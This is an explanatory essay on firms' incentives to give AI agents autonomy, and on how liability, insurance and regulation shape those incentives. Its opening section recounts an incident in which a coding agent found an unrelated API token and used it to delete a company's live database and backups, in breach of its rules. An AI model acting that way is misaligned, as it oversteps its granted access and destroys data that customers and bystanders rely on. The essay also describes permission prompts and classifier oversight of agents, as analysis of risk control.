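# Private incentives to trust autonomous AI agents, and how liability, insurance and regulation can correct them

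## What it means for a firm to trust an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions towards a goal it has been given, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or moving money, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. A firm that uses an agent has to decide how much the agent may do before a person checks, and it trusts the agent to the extent that it lets it act without asking. The firm keeps the time and wages this saves, but if the agent makes a serious mistake, part of the loss may fall on the firm's customers or on people who have no dealings with it. Societies have long used liability law, insurance and regulation to deal with similar mismatches in factories and on roads.

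### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small American company whose software runs car rental firms' daily operations, including reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, which its customers relied on, and the backups on 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool from Anysphere, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds.

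The agent had been doing a routine job in a staging environment, a test version of the software where mistakes should do no harm, when it hit a mismatch in its login credentials. It then found an API token, a kind of digital key, in a file unrelated to the job and used it to send Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data, a command to delete a storage volume. That volume held both the live database and the backups. Railway's system carried out the command immediately, without requiring confirmation, and the newest copy that PocketOS could still reach was three months old.

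Crane had created the key only to add and remove web domains, and heise online's *AI agent deletes data* quotes his statement that PocketOS had no idea the same key could delete databases. He also complained that Railway's keys could not be limited to particular tasks. Railway disputes part of this. Its engineer Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower kinds of key existed and that this one carried the widest access available, though he conceded that the process for creating a key did not make the right choice obvious. When some social media users blamed PocketOS for allowing the agent too much access, Crane answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it," according to Information Age.

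That answer is accurate but incomplete, and it also shows how a firm can trust an agent without meaning to. PocketOS put an agent that could run commands on a machine where such a key was stored in a file, and Railway had designed a system in which the key gave access to everything. These choices gave the agent the power to delete the live database, though nobody at PocketOS had decided to allow that.

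PocketOS had adopted the agent for its speed, and the deletion did not change Crane's mind about using AI. He told ABC News that he would keep using it every day, adding, "I think you'd be stupid not to" (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). The disruption spread much further than the gain. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

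Crane got the data back because Railway keeps off-site copies for disasters. Its chief executive told ABC News that his team restored the backups within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Crane had announced the recovery by 27 April, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes it as apparently complete. The lasting harm was therefore a weekend of confusion and manual work. It would have been far greater without those copies, which Crane did not know about when he wrote his first account.

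### The parties

The developer is the company that builds the model on which an agent runs, in this case Anthropic. The deployer is the firm that puts the agent to work and decides what it may do without asking, here PocketOS. Anysphere and Railway were neither. Anysphere supplied the software around the model, and Railway supplied the system on which the agent acted. Supply chains with this many companies are common, and Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on liability for agents, discusses them as the "many hands" problem. When several companies have each contributed, it is hard to prove that any one of them caused the harm.

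A third party is someone who is harmed by an AI agent and has no contract with the agent's deployer. The rental firms were paying customers of PocketOS, so they were not third parties. They could have asked about its backups before signing up, and afterwards they could complain, demand money back or move to a competitor. The driver waiting at the counter, who had booked with the rental firm and had no dealings with PocketOS, was a third party. Such drivers could not have bargained over how PocketOS used its agents, and most would never have known that it used any.

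### From approving everything to checking nothing

A deployer controls an agent mainly through the autonomy setting, its choice of which actions the agent may take without human approval. In the most cautious setting, a person approves every action. A looser setting requires approval only for selected actions, such as payments above some amount or anything that touches live data. The deployer can also have software review actions, letting ordinary ones through and stopping those that look dangerous. In the least cautious setting, the agent acts without any review.

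Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers versions of all of these, as the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains. In manual use, the program shows the user a permission prompt before it runs a command. Users who tire of the prompts can write rules that allow certain commands without one. In "auto mode", a separate program called a classifier checks each action and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to showing permission prompts. Another mode skips permission checks.

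Researchers have drawn up finer scales of autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting agents by risk, traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. It adopts the five levels that Feng and colleagues set out in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which are named for the human's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver hears from the agent only when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs a sign-off, and may set the conditions for that in advance. An observer can read the activity logs but can intervene only by pressing an emergency off switch. The scale tracks who does the planning as well as what the agent is permitted to do, but its upper levels correspond closely to the looser autonomy settings.

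An instruction to an agent is a much weaker control than an autonomy setting. PocketOS had configured Cursor with explicit safety rules, and the text the agent produced afterwards cites a rule against destructive commands the user hasn't requested. (That text became famous as a "confession", but Live Science points out that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, so it is poor evidence of why the agent acted.) The rule was only text in the model's input, and no mechanism enforced it. Crane concluded that enforcement has to be built into the systems that carry out the action, such as those that issue keys or handle deletions.

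Access matters as much as permission, because an agent that may act freely inside a sealed test environment can do little damage, while one with broad access to a firm's systems can do a great deal even if it needs approval for most actions. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, an announcement from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), advises firms to limit both an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data.

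### Two ways to get it wrong

With any of these settings, a deployer can make two opposite errors. One is misplaced trust, which allows a harmful action, as at PocketOS, and the other is misplaced control, which holds up an action that would have been harmless or useful. For example, a programmer may come back from lunch to find that the agent has spent the hour waiting for permission to run a routine test. The firm then loses that time and whatever it would have gained by letting the agent continue.

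The errors can differ enormously in size. Anyone at PocketOS who had seen the words "delete volume" on a screen might have refused in ten seconds, and because nobody did, many businesses lost a working Saturday. But the firm could not know in advance which command would be dangerous. To catch it by hand, someone would also have had to read all the harmless commands that came before it, perhaps for months, so the fair comparison is between the lost Saturday and all that reading. A sensible level of control depends on how often dangerous actions come up, how bad they are, and how well the reviewer can spot them.

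The losses from delay and from mistakes tend to fall on different people. Delay hurts the deployer itself, through wages and missed deadlines, and its managers notice quickly. A bad deletion or mistaken payment can hurt customers and third parties, and the deployer often pays for only part of that loss. There are plenty of exceptions. An agent that wipes its deployer's old marketing drafts harms nobody else. Excessive caution can also harm outsiders, who lose the benefits of a useful agent if firms hold it back. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, notes that AI may benefit people who neither build nor use it, for example through fewer road accidents once self-driving cars improve.

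Experience corrects too little trust more readily than too much. A firm feels the burden of needless approvals every day, but it may go years without a serious accident even if its agent is unsafe. Computer Weekly quotes a warning from IMDA, the Singaporean agency behind the guidance, about "automation bias", the tendency to over-trust an automated system that has worked reliably in the past. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and benchmarks, lists over-reliance as a risk even at the lowest level of autonomy.

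Requiring more approvals can increase misplaced trust, because a person who has clicked "yes" to fifty harmless requests is apt to click "yes" to the next one. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists "meaningless approvals" as an open problem for agents that ask only occasionally. Anthropic reports that its users approve nearly every permission prompt, and that in its tests an automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. Anthropic sells the product and arranged the tests, so the result deserves some caution, though the behaviour is familiar. One of its customers, the payroll company Gusto, adopted the automated check because prompt fatigue was pushing engineers towards switching off permission checks entirely. When staff approve requests without checking them, the firm still has to wait for each approval but is as exposed to the agent's mistakes as if it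 had let the agent act alone.

For this reason, IMDA recommends that firms save human approval for significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regularly audit whether the oversight still works. Anthropic advises users of its automated check to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

A deployer or its suppliers can also reduce the damage from misplaced trust without adding approvals. At the time of the deletion, Railway gave people who deleted a volume through its website 48 hours to undo the deletion, but the route the agent used had no such delay. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to that route, so the same mistake would now be reversible.

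### Who pays for the mistake

An externality is a cost or benefit of a firm's choice that falls on others and does not enter the firm's accounts. A bar that plays loud music until three in the morning keeps the takings, while its neighbours lose sleep and receive no compensation. Because the lost sleep is not one of the bar's expenses, the music goes on later than it would if the owner had to pay for it. Externalities can also be beneficial. When a shopkeeper clears snow from the pavement, every passer-by walks more safely. A driver's wasted morning at a rental counter is an externality of PocketOS's choices about its agent, unless a rule or agreement makes PocketOS pay for it. The rental firms' trouble is only partly an externality, because PocketOS loses the fees of any firm that leaves.

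Negligence is the most familiar rule for making those who cause harm pay for it. It makes people liable only if the harm came from their failure to take reasonable care. Suppose a shopper slips on spilt milk in a supermarket and sprains a wrist. If the milk had been there all afternoon while staff walked round it, the supermarket has probably been negligent. If a bottle broke seconds earlier and an employee was already on the way with a mop, it probably has not, and the shopper bears the cost of the injury. For a firm that deploys an agent, the question is whether a reasonable firm would have given the agent the same freedom and access.

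Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays for it, however careful they were. The law usually reserves this rule for unusually dangerous activities, as Interface notes. If a demolition company brings down a chimney with explosives and cracks the windows across the street, it pays for the glass even if it followed every precaution. The neighbours do not have to find a flaw in its methods. The company therefore has a reason to ask whether it should use explosives at all.

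Moral hazard is the weaker incentive to take care when someone else, such as an insurer, pays for the loss. Drivers who have bought full cover on a rental car may squeeze it into a space they would never try with their own. They don't want to scratch the car, but they are less careful because a scratch would cost them nothing. Moral hazard can also arise without insurance. Railway's off-site copies rescued PocketOS, so Railway customers who have read about the rescue have slightly less reason to keep their own backups.

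## How to compare a firm's gain from autonomy with the loss others bear

A deployer that lets its agents act alone weighs what this saves against what the firm itself might lose. To learn whether the choice also suits everyone else, someone has to do the sum again with other people's losses included. The method has five steps:

1. List the autonomy settings.
2. Estimate what each would gain and cost the firm in an ordinary year.
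3. Estimate the expected loss to third parties.
4. Work out how much of that loss the firm would pay.
5. Rank the settings twice, once for the firm and once for society.

Expected loss is the chance of an accident multiplied by what it would cost, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $1,000 counts as $10.

### A worked example

Suppose a firm with $200 million in assets runs agents that maintain software other businesses rely on. A bad enough mistake would spread through those businesses and cost their customers $5 billion, and those customers have no contract with the firm. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. The firm can choose among three settings: under A, a person approves every action; under B, a person approves only selected actions; and under C, nobody approves any.

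The firm measures its gain against A, so A's gain is zero. B saves $2 million a year in wages and waiting time, and C saves $3 million. Only real savings count toward the gain. If the agents merely helped the firm take a customer from a rival that would have served them just as well, the firm's gain would be the rival's loss. The example also leaves out what competitors choose, which can change how much a cautious setting costs.

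The firm's own losses come from mistakes that harm only the firm, such as those that require staff to restore files or redo work. These losses are $0.5 million a year under both B and C. Small mistakes happen often, so a firm can usually estimate this figure from a few months of its own records.

Its records are much less useful for estimating the risk of the large accident. Suppose the chance of one in any year is 1 in 5,000 under B and 1 in 1,000 under C. The expected loss to third parties is then $1 million a year under B and $5 million under C. Suppose also, for now, that A has no accident risk. This understates A's risk, since reviewers miss some dangerous actions.

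Suppose that after an accident a court orders the firm to pay for all the harm. The firm can pay only the $200 million it has. Its expected payment is therefore $0.04 million a year under B ($200 million divided by 5,000) and $0.2 million a year under C. The people harmed bear the other 96% of the loss.

| $ million a year | A: approve everything | B: approve selected actions | C: approve nothing |
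|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Firm's own losses | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected loss to third parties | 0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| Part of that loss the firm would pay | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| **Net result for the firm** | 0 | 1.46 | 2.3 |
| **Net result for society** | 0 | +0.5 | −2.5 |

The firm picks C. For society, meaning everybody including the firm's owners, B is best and C is worse than never letting the agents act alone. Society's total counts the harm in full but leaves out the damages the firm pays, because they only move money from the firm to the victims.

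The problem is the step from B to C, which earns the firm another $1 million a year but adds $4 million to third parties' expected loss, of which the firm would pay $0.16 million. B also leaves third parties with losses the firm does not pay for, but it is still worth having because its savings exceed all the harm it is expected to cause. Some risk to third parties is therefore not enough reason to reject a setting.

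The total also leaves out what outsiders gain. If C made the businesses' services cheaper or quicker for their customers, that benefit would belong in society's row. C would match B only if this benefit were $3 million a year larger under C than under B. The total also counts a dollar lost by a stranger as equal to a dollar gained by the firm. Anyone who thinks uncompensated victims deserve extra weight will judge C even more harshly.

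### Why the firm's share is so small

A person or firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages that a court could award. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that liability beyond what such a party can pay does not affect its decisions. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that brings $100,000 of liability the same as one that brings $30,000, since either would take everything.

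In Shavell's model, care costs the injurer *x* and reduces the chance of an accident, *p*(*x*). If an accident does harm *h*, the best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. A risk-neutral injurer who must pay for any harm, but whose assets *y* are smaller than *h*, can lose only *y* and so minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead. Each extra precaution saves this injurer less than it saves society, so the injurer takes too little care, or none at all if *y* is small enough.

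Shavell separates this from a second error, taking on an activity that is not worth its risks. An electric utility might build a nuclear plant because its assets limit what it can lose, and then spend too little on running it safely. A deployer can likewise give agents a job they should not do at all, or supervise them too loosely on a suitable job.

The firm in the example would choose B over C if its assets exceeded $1.25 billion. Moving to C brings in $1 million but raises the yearly chance of losing everything by 4 in 5,000, and above that level of assets the expected loss is larger than the gain. The threshold is a quarter of the harm, so a firm can make the right choice without being able to pay for the whole accident, but it must be able to pay for much more than $200 million.

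That calculation assumes strict liability. Under negligence, if a court regarded B as reasonable care, the firm would pay nothing for an accident under B and would switch from C to B at $1 billion. At $200 million it would pick C under either rule. Negligence gives the stronger incentive here because taking reasonable care frees the firm from liability, whereas under strict liability care only makes it less likely that the firm will have to pay. Shavell proved a general version of this result, but the proof assumes that care takes effort and doesn't use up the injurer's money. When care costs money, *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that injurers take more care under strict liability.

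Limited assets cap what a firm pays, and difficulties of proof reduce the chance that it pays anything. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, criticize earlier writers for treating injurers who cannot pay and injurers who are never caught as the same problem. If victims could trace and prove only half of all accidents, the firm's expected payment under C would fall from $0.2 million to $0.1 million. Courts could in principle offset this by doubling the award in the cases they do see, but only if the firm has the money to pay it.

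The "many hands" problem makes tracing harder with agents, and some agents may have no known owner. *How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests that the law may eventually have to require anyone who deploys a capable agent to place it in a registered company, so that users cannot release anonymous agents. These companies would have limited liability, however, so victims might have someone to sue but still recover too little money. The paper responds that existing doctrines already let courts hold the owners of such companies liable in some cases, and it leaves open whether owners should bear more liability.

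Contracts can also move a loss away from the firm that chose the setting. A deployer may limit what its customers can claim, or a supplier may agree to cover claims against the deployer, which is called an indemnity. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) notes that buyers of generative AI systems can already get indemnities. A contract cannot remove the rights of someone who never signed it, so the driver at the rental counter keeps whatever claim the law provides. However, the contract can shift the cost of that claim to another company, which may have no control over the agent's permissions.

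The division of liability between developer and deployer is often uncertain as well. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) quotes an agent developer's warning to investors that it may face claims "even where the customer configured, deployed, or supervised the agent". If the developer did pay, victims in the worked example could recover more than $200 million. But the developer's payment would not make the deployer more careful, and if it replaced some of the deployer's own payment, the deployer would have less reason to be careful.

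Some firms may expect a government bailout or subsidy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) calls the resulting moral hazard "charity hazard". A company with $200 million in assets can probably expect the government to let it fail, but one that runs payments for half a country's banks might expect to keep some of its assets even after a disaster. If the government compensates the victims instead, taxpayers bear the cost and society's total loss stays the same.

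The manager who chooses the setting may have less at stake than the firm. Under C the chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000 a year, so a manager who stays for five years has a 99.5% chance of leaving before one happens. Meanwhile, the manager can report an extra $1 million in savings every year. The owners might prefer a longer view, but they cannot easily tell a manager who saved money from one who took a risk that has not yet gone wrong. Trout lists managers' interest in short-term profits among the distortions that can lead a firm to take too little care.

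### A test with American factories

A Supreme Court ruling in 1998 let two economists test whether companies that stand to lose less take less care. Under Superfund, an American law of 1980, the Environmental Protection Agency can make polluters pay to clean up toxic sites, even after the sites have closed. Clean-ups cost $43 million on average, and some cost far more. If a subsidiary goes bankrupt before it can pay, the agency may seek the rest from the parent company.

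Regional appeals courts had disagreed about when a parent company must pay for a subsidiary's pollution. Some made the parent pay if it controlled the subsidiary or could have done so, while others required fraud or another abuse of the company form. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court ruled that a parent that had not abused the company form would pay only if it had operated the polluting facility itself. Parents whose subsidiaries had plants in the stricter regions thus gained a protection that parents elsewhere already had.

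Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference as a natural experiment. They used a difference-in-differences design, subtracting the change in emissions at plants where the ruling altered little from the change at plants whose parents had gained protection, to cancel out nationwide trends. The data covered 6,953 parent companies from 1994 to 2003, with an average of 2.8 plants each. The main estimates compared plants that had the same parent, and plants that used the same chemicals.

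In the five years after the ruling, toxic emissions into the ground rose by 5% to 9% at the affected plants relative to the others. Plants with no parent company, for which the ruling changed nothing, showed no increase. This makes a local boom or a change in attitudes to pollution a less likely cause.

The affected plants had cut back on cleaner production processes, such as better equipment or better-controlled chemical reactions. Akey and Appel put the reduction at 15% to 17% in their introduction, and at 16% to 35% in the detailed results, which cover several samples. They found no change in cheaper measures such as better record-keeping. Output and employment hardly changed, so the plants were not simply producing more.

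The extra pollution came from subsidiaries with weaker credit, where a parent was most likely to face an unpaid bill. It was also greater where the parent was close to financial distress, and where executives' pay rose with the volatility of the company's shares. This fits the argument about managers, although pay that rewards volatility is not quite the same as a short horizon. Akey and Appel advise caution about these comparisons because the two groups of plants differed in other ways within each subgroup.

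A later ruling, the 2008 Apex Oil decision, allowed a test in the opposite direction. It made it harder for companies to escape certain clean-up obligations through bankruptcy. That left less money for their creditors, which gave the creditors a reason to press these companies to be careful. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) finds that lenders then charged more and that pollution fell among companies near bankruptcy that released the chemicals in question.

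The two studies give good evidence that firms respond to the part of a loss that they would have to pay, but they are a poor guide to how strongly a deployer would respond. Factory waste is a steady by-product that people can measure, whereas the accident in the worked example is sudden and rare. A 5% to 9% rise in emissions is far smaller than the fivefold rise in risk between B and C. American factories also had to obey a separate law on how working sites handle their waste, which probably kept some of them from polluting more. A deployer under no comparable rule might respond more strongly.

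### How much checking is worth paying for

The worked example offers three fixed settings, but a firm can also spend a little more or a little less on checking what its agents do. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model that decision. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that can do most intellectual work.) In slightly simplified notation, the firm chooses how many agents to use and how much to spend on checking so as to maximise

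profit = *pY* − *c*(*V*) − *rK* − *ℓX*.

Here *pY* is revenue, or price times output. *V* is the budget for checking, which the paper calls verification, and *c*(*V*) is its cost to the firm. (The paper writes this budget as *B*, changed here to avoid confusion with setting B.) *rK* is the computing bill. *X* is the risk that unchecked agents create, and *ℓ*, the "priced liability wedge", is the degree to which that risk costs the firm money through damages, insurance or lost reputation.

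The risk depends on three things:

*X* = (1 − *τ*)(1 − *s*)*L*.

*L* is the amount of work that agents do, *s* is the share of it that the firm verifies, and *τ* measures from 0 to 1 how well the agents' behaviour matches what people want. Suppose agents perform 1,000 tasks, the firm checks 90% of them, and *τ* is 0.95. Then *X* is 0.05 × 0.1 × 1,000, or 5. *X* falls when agents behave more as people want or the firm checks a larger share of their work, and rises when agents do more work.

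For a given amount of agent work, the firm picks the budget that minimises the cost of checking plus the cost of liability, *c*(*V*) + *ℓ*(1 − *τ*)(1 − *s*(*V*))*L*. At the best budget,

*c*′(*V*) = *ℓ*(1 − *τ*)*L s*′(*V*).

The left side is the cost of slightly more checking, and the right side is the liability that this checking would avoid. The firm adds checks until the two are equal, so it checks more when liability is higher or when it uses more agents, and less when the agents are better behaved. As *ℓ* approaches zero, the right side does too. More checking then saves the firm almost nothing, so its checking budget falls to the lowest feasible level.

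If *X* measured harm in dollars in the worked example, a firm that paid for all the harm it caused would have an *ℓ* of 1, while the firm with $200 million would have an *ℓ* of 0.04. The second firm would spend another dollar on checking only if this prevented at least $25 of expected harm to third parties, even though society gains whenever that dollar prevents more than $1 of expected harm.

In a footnote, Catalini and colleagues add that one firm's checking helps others by producing tools, precedents and knowledge about safety that they can use. Each firm weighs the full cost of its checking against only a fraction of the social loss that the checking prevents. Whenever that fraction is below one, firms check less than a planner who counted everyone's losses would want.

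Catalini and colleagues do not estimate *ℓ* or measure how quickly checking reduces risk, so their model cannot show how large the shortfall is. The model also leaves out insolvency. Its penalty, *ℓX*, grows with the risk without limit, so a higher penalty always leads to more checking. In the worked example, by contrast, a firm that loses everything at $200 million would have no reason to change its setting if a court could award $10 billion instead of $5 billion. For such a firm, *ℓ* depends on its finances as well as on the law.

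The fall to the minimum is also partly due to a simplification. In the full profit function, output depends partly on how much of the work the firm has verified, but the smaller problem of choosing the budget leaves out revenue. A firm whose customers pay more for reliable work would keep checking even if *ℓ* were zero, but it would concentrate on mistakes that customers notice, which are not always the ones that hurt third parties.

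### When the accident is less likely, or nobody knows how likely

Suppose both accident chances are ten times lower, 1 in 50,000 under B and 1 in 10,000 under C. The expected loss to third parties falls to $0.1 million a year under B and $0.5 million under C. Society now gains $1.4 million from B and $2 million from C, while the firm nets about $1.5 million and $2.48 million, so C is best for both. The firm would still pay only 4% of the damage, but making it pay in full would no longer change its choice, and a rule that forced it back to B would cost society $0.6 million a year.

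The same sum shows where each ranking changes as the two chances rise or fall together:

| Accident chances, compared with the base figures | Best for society | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a quarter | C | C |
| A quarter to 1.5 times | B | C |
| 1.5 to 6.25 times | A | C |
| 6.25 to 37.5 times | A | B |
| More than 37.5 times | A | A |

Since these bands are wide, a rough estimate is often enough, but even that can be hard to get. A firm that has run its agents for three years without a disaster has learned almost nothing about whether the yearly chance of one is below 1 in 1,000. To be 95% confident that it is, the firm would need about 3,000 disaster-free years, or one such year from each of 3,000 similar firms. Firms also replace their agents too often for old records to describe the current ones well.

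Engineers who face this problem with nuclear plants break a possible accident into steps they can study separately. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes two of their tools. An event tree starts with something going wrong and traces what could happen next, with a probability for each branch. A fault tree shows which combinations of failures would cause the accident.

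Under setting C, an agent might issue a disastrous command in one year out of ten, the receiving system might carry out one in ten such commands without objecting, and recovery might fail one time in ten. Multiplying these gives a yearly chance of an unrecovered disaster of 1 in 1,000. If B requires approval for four out of five disastrous commands, and the reviewer stops all of those, the chance falls to 1 in 5,000. Each number is still a guess, but staff can test the receiving system and rehearse the recovery.

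Multiplying the chances in this way is safe only if each one assumes the earlier failures have already happened. At PocketOS, a single command could delete both the live database and the backups, so treating the two losses as independent would have made the estimated risk much too low.

When analysts have no tests or records, they ask experts. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends combining expert judgments with new evidence by Bayesian methods, which adjust an initial belief according to how well it predicted that evidence. The paper also warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, well-known failure. Suitable experts are also scarce. To estimate how much AI helps attackers, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used human experts for only one of its risk models and used language models to simulate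 expert panels for the rest.

Suppose a firm thinks the base chances and chances ten times lower are equally likely to be right. Ten years without an accident under C should reduce its belief in the base chances only from 50% to 49.8%, because an accident-free decade was very likely either way. The firm would learn far more from a log of dangerous commands that a safeguard had blocked, since these happen often enough to count. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* similarly estimates losses from an agent's observed behaviour, the setting in which it works and the exposure of its deployer's customers.

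The size of the loss from an accident may be as uncertain as its probability. *Dark Speculation* (2025) models the two separately and notes that someone must describe the range of possible losses before the calculation can begin. That range may be very wide, with a few enormous accidents causing most of the damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* acknowledges that people find such extremes hard to estimate by intuition.

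The firm also pays a smaller share of the harm when accidents vary widely in size. Suppose that nine accidents in ten cost $100 million and the tenth costs $49.1 billion. The average is still $5 billion, but the firm pays $100 million nine times and its full $200 million once, or $110 million on average. Its share drops from 4% to 2.2%, even though its assets and the average harm are the same.

A decision-maker who cannot estimate the chance of an accident can instead work out how high it would have to be to change the decision. C brings in $1 million a year more than B, and an accident costs $5 billion, so C is better for society only if it adds less than 1 in 5,000 to the yearly chance of an accident. The firm has $200 million to lose, so it would accept an addition of up to 1 in 200. A regulator or a board can then ask for evidence that the added chance is below 1 in 5,000, and this is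 easier to argue about than the exact chance.

Disagreement about the chance does not justify picking the most convenient estimate, because expected loss depends on the average of the plausible chances, and the higher ones raise that average a lot. If the firm thinks the base chances and the much lower ones are equally likely, society can expect to gain $0.95 million a year from B and lose $0.25 million a year from C. The firm would have to be more than five-sixths sure of the lower chances before C became the better choice for society. Staying with B while the firm gathers evidence costs at most $1 million a year.

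Limiting the damage from an accident may be easier than estimating how likely it is. A firm can see what its agents can reach by examining keys, permissions and backups. If narrower access cut the damage from the worst accident from $5 billion to $500 million, society would gain $2 million a year from C, even if the chance of an accident stayed at 1 in 1,000. The firm's $200 million would then cover 40% of the harm.

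## How to tell whether competition will punish a cautious firm

The firm in the worked example faced no rivals when it chose setting C. Rivals matter because they may pass their savings on to customers. A firm that saves less must then match their lower prices out of its own profit.

### Ten firms in one market

Suppose ten such firms compete, and each earns $1 million a year while all of them use A. If all ten move to C, each gains $2.3 million a year after its own losses and the damages it can expect to pay. But firms can win customers from each other by charging a little less, so prices fall until each firm earns $1 million a year again and the $2.3 million goes to each firm's customers.

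A more careful firm also has to charge the new price. At B, it gains only $1.46 million but loses $2.3 million from the price cut, so its profit drops to $0.16 million. At A, it loses $1.3 million a year. With $200 million in assets, it could survive those losses for a long time, but its owners would probably not let it.

C beats B by $0.84 million a year in this market, the same as for the firm on its own, so competition has not made C more tempting. But it has removed the profit that a conscientious owner could have given up to avoid C. A firm that kept its savings would earn $2.46 million at B and $3.3 million at C, and some owners would accept the smaller profit.

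So far the firms have no reason to regret choosing C, since they earn $1 million whether all of them use B or all use C. That changes if an accident at one firm hurts the others. Suppose that after a disaster at any firm, clients take their software work back in house, and each of the other nine firms loses $100 million of business. A firm then expects to lose $0.18 million a year from its rivals' accidents if all nine use B (nine chances of 1 in 5,000, times $100 million), and $0.9 million if all nine use C.

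| One firm's profit, $ million a year | Nine rivals at B | Nine rivals at C |
|---|---|---|
| The firm uses B | 0.82 | −0.74 |
| The firm uses C | 1.66 | 0.10 |

Each of the ten firms would earn $0.82 million if all were at B, but only $0.10 million if all were at C. Yet each firm earns $0.84 million more by being at C, whatever the others do, because its own setting doesn't change its rivals' prices or accidents. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which two suspects would both do better if both kept quiet, but each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does.

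With these numbers, the dilemma appears only when firms pass more than a seventh of their savings on to customers through lower prices. If they kept all the savings, each would earn $2.4 million with everyone at C and $2.28 million with everyone at B, so they would jointly prefer C even after allowing for one another's accidents.

Third parties have no say in whether firms choose B or C. If all ten firms use C, the chance of at least one $5 billion accident is about 1 in 100 a year, compared with 1 in 500 if they all use B. Customers pay $8.4 million a year less under C than under B, but the expected loss to third parties is $40 million a year higher.

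### What breaks the dilemma

A rule that held all ten firms at B would raise each firm's profit by $0.72 million, so firms in the dilemma have a reason to ask for regulation. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies made a similar request when they signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI research.

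Such a rule needs enforcement, because each firm would still gain $0.84 million a year by secretly using C. If inspectors caught one breach in four each year, the fine would have to exceed $3.36 million to deter this.

Customers can also end the dilemma by paying more for a careful supplier. A firm at B needs an extra $0.84 million a year to do as well as it would at C, or $8,400 from each client if it has a hundred. Clients must be able to check that the firm uses B. Otherwise every firm would advertise B, and clients would have no reason to pay extra.

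An agreement may be enough for a small group of firms. Suppose all ten agree to use B, and one cheats. It gains $0.84 million in the first year, but if the others notice and go back to C, it earns $0.72 million less in each later year than it would have under the agreement. Cheating is then profitable only for a firm that doesn't expect to be in business for more than about two years, or one that expects nobody to notice. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Anthropic set similar conditions when it floated a global mechanism for slowing AI development. The leading labs would have to take part and have a credible way to show that they had slowed.

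Trout describes how American nuclear operators managed to police one another. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, they realised that a disaster at any plant could turn the public against all of them. They founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and relies mostly on peer pressure. It once got two top executives at a plant owner dismissed by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator. That regulator can revoke a plant's licence, so government enforcement always backed the operators' agreement.

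Deployers of AI agents would find this harder. There are far more of them, spread across many industries, and a competition authority may see an agreement that keeps prices $8.4 million higher as a cartel. Trout lists antitrust law among the obstacles even for the few leading developers.

### The same dilemma among individual users

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, finds a prisoner's dilemma among people who use AI for their own work. Each user can be "responsible", checking the output when the task calls for it, or "delegative", accepting whatever is good enough to use. Hila ranks the four possible payoffs as

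*T* > *R* > *P* > *S*.

*T* is the payoff for delegating while others check, *R* for checking when everyone checks, *P* for delegating when everyone delegates, and *S* for checking while others delegate. In the ten-firm example, the payoffs from highest to lowest are $1.66 million (*T*), $0.82 million (*R*), $0.10 million (*P*) and a loss of $0.74 million (*S*).

Hila calls the bad outcome "delegation lock-in". Careful users stop checking because they fall behind the majority who don't. In slightly simplified notation, the benefit of delegating when *n* people do it is

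*U*(*n*) = *Q*(*n*)/*C* + *rn*,

where *Q* is the quality of the results, *C* is the effort they take, and *r* measures how much a user gains from working the same way as each additional person. Beyond some level of adoption, *Q* starts to fall, because undetected errors spread and people lose the skill to spot them. The benefit of delegating nevertheless keeps rising as long as *r* is larger than the quality lost with each new user, divided by *C*. People can therefore go on delegating while the results get worse.

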